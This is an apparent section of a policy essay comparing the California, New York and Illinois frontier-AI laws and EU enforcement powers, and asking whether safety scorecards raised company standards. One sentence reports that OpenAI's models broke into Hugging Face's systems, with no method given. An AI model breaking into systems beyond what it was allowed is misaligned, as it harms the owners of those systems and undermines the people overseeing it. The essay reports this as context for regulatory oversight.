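The obvious solution is for companies to act together. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having an option to slow or pause development of the most advanced models, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that all of them would stop only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the US and China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. None of them offered to stop first, and their proposals leave out what would start or end a pause and who would decide.

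### The minimum that laws now require

A law can solve part of this problem because it applies to competitors too. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on the most advanced models. The laws' main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train.

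| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Publish a framework covering thresholds, safeguards, security and governance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summarise risk assessments when releasing a model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Justify major changes to the framework within 30 days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
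| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| State a risk tolerance as a probability and severity | No | No | No |
| Promise to pause | No | No | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The required subjects overlap with much of what the scorecards grade. Thresholds fall under SaferAI's risk analysis, security and other safeguards under risk treatment, and internal oversight under governance. Incident reporting and summaries of test results are closer to the Future of Life Institute's Information Sharing domain.

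But the laws mostly require companies to cover a subject without specifying how well. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten topics and requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each. A company could probably comply with a short, general account of every topic, which SaferAI would score at 10% or 25%.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has almost the same list but requires a description "in detail". How much this adds will depend largely on a new office in New York's financial regulator, which can make rules under the law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

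The duty to justify changes addresses a weakness in company frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind both loosened theirs in 2025 without clear explanations. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments. Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research had given twice the 2020–2024 pace as an example, but the company changed the wording to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". California's law still allows large developers to make such changes, but requires them to explain the changes publicly.

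Illinois requires the most. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor with expertise in AI safety and no financial interest in the company, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out its safety duties. The company then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

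This could bring other companies closer to Anthropic, which already commissions a yearly compliance review. But the audit has the same limit as that review. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that auditors check each company against its own standards, so a company with a weak framework can pass.

The EU's rules may be stricter. The Code of Practice sets criteria for companies' frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues say some of its provisions resemble SaferAI's. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), developers of the most advanced models must address cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. Many companies' frameworks leave out manipulation, and only Google DeepMind's covered all four risk areas SaferAI suggests.

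Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. France's Mistral came last in the Future of Life Institute's latest index, but the institute finished collecting evidence two months before these powers began, so Mistral's grade is weak evidence of whether the powers work.

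Regulators still need to know when something goes wrong. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the EU lawmaker Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026).

The American state laws may not last in their present form. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would override them for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would also override state AI laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. The House draft could remove part of the legal minimum, while the Senate draft could replace it with something stronger.

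The US government has already intervened without a new law. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to order the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that required transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules. That is a reasonable argument against writing today's best test into law, but a weaker one against requiring each company to choose and publish a risk limit, since the company could update the number as the science improves.

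### Have the scorecards raised standards?

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at AI companies. He pointed out that companies had shown little or no interest at first but five of nine took part in 2026, which he said "shows that they care."

Answering the survey shows that companies care a little, but it takes far less effort than changing how they test or release their models, and the institute gives credit for answering. The five companies that replied were also the five highest ranked. The bottom four, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, didn't respond, so the survey had the least influence on the companies with the lowest standards.

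Newly published policies are better evidence. Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy after losing marks in the index for not doing so. xAI got zero in SaferAI's first ratings in October 2024, published a draft framework the following February, and scored 16% in the latest study. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the 2026 index, and reviewers credited its newer framework for giving more detail on identifying risks.

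The scorecards aren't the only possible cause, though. xAI had promised to publish a framework at the Seoul summit before SaferAI rated it. The Future of Life Institute itself says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached.

Z.ai is a counterexample. The institute has graded it since 2024, when it was called Zhipu AI, and it had also promised a framework at Seoul. The pressure was apparently enough to get Z.ai to answer the 2026 survey, but it still had no published framework.

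Companies have mostly weakened the commitments that require sacrifice. The four leading American companies weakened their pause promises while several organisations were grading them. Of the eight companies in both of the last two editions of the institute's index, four received a lower overall grade in 2026 and only Meta received a higher one. Anthropic's grade for its framework rose after it dropped its general pause promise, so the index gave other companies little reason to fear doing the same.

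Stelling and colleagues say research suggests that public evaluation influences AI developers, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. But none of the four works they cite for this is a study of AI companies, and one is about contraceptive use among Nigerian teenagers, presumably a citation error. General research on corporate reputation makes the effect plausible but doesn't show that it has happened at AI companies.

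In its latest recommendations, the institute asked Anthropic to restore its pause commitment and OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the company's Safety Advisory Group. Both changes would limit what the companies can do, and none of the three state laws requires either one. If either company makes the change asked of it, a legal deadline is much less likely to be the reason than it is for the frameworks published so far.
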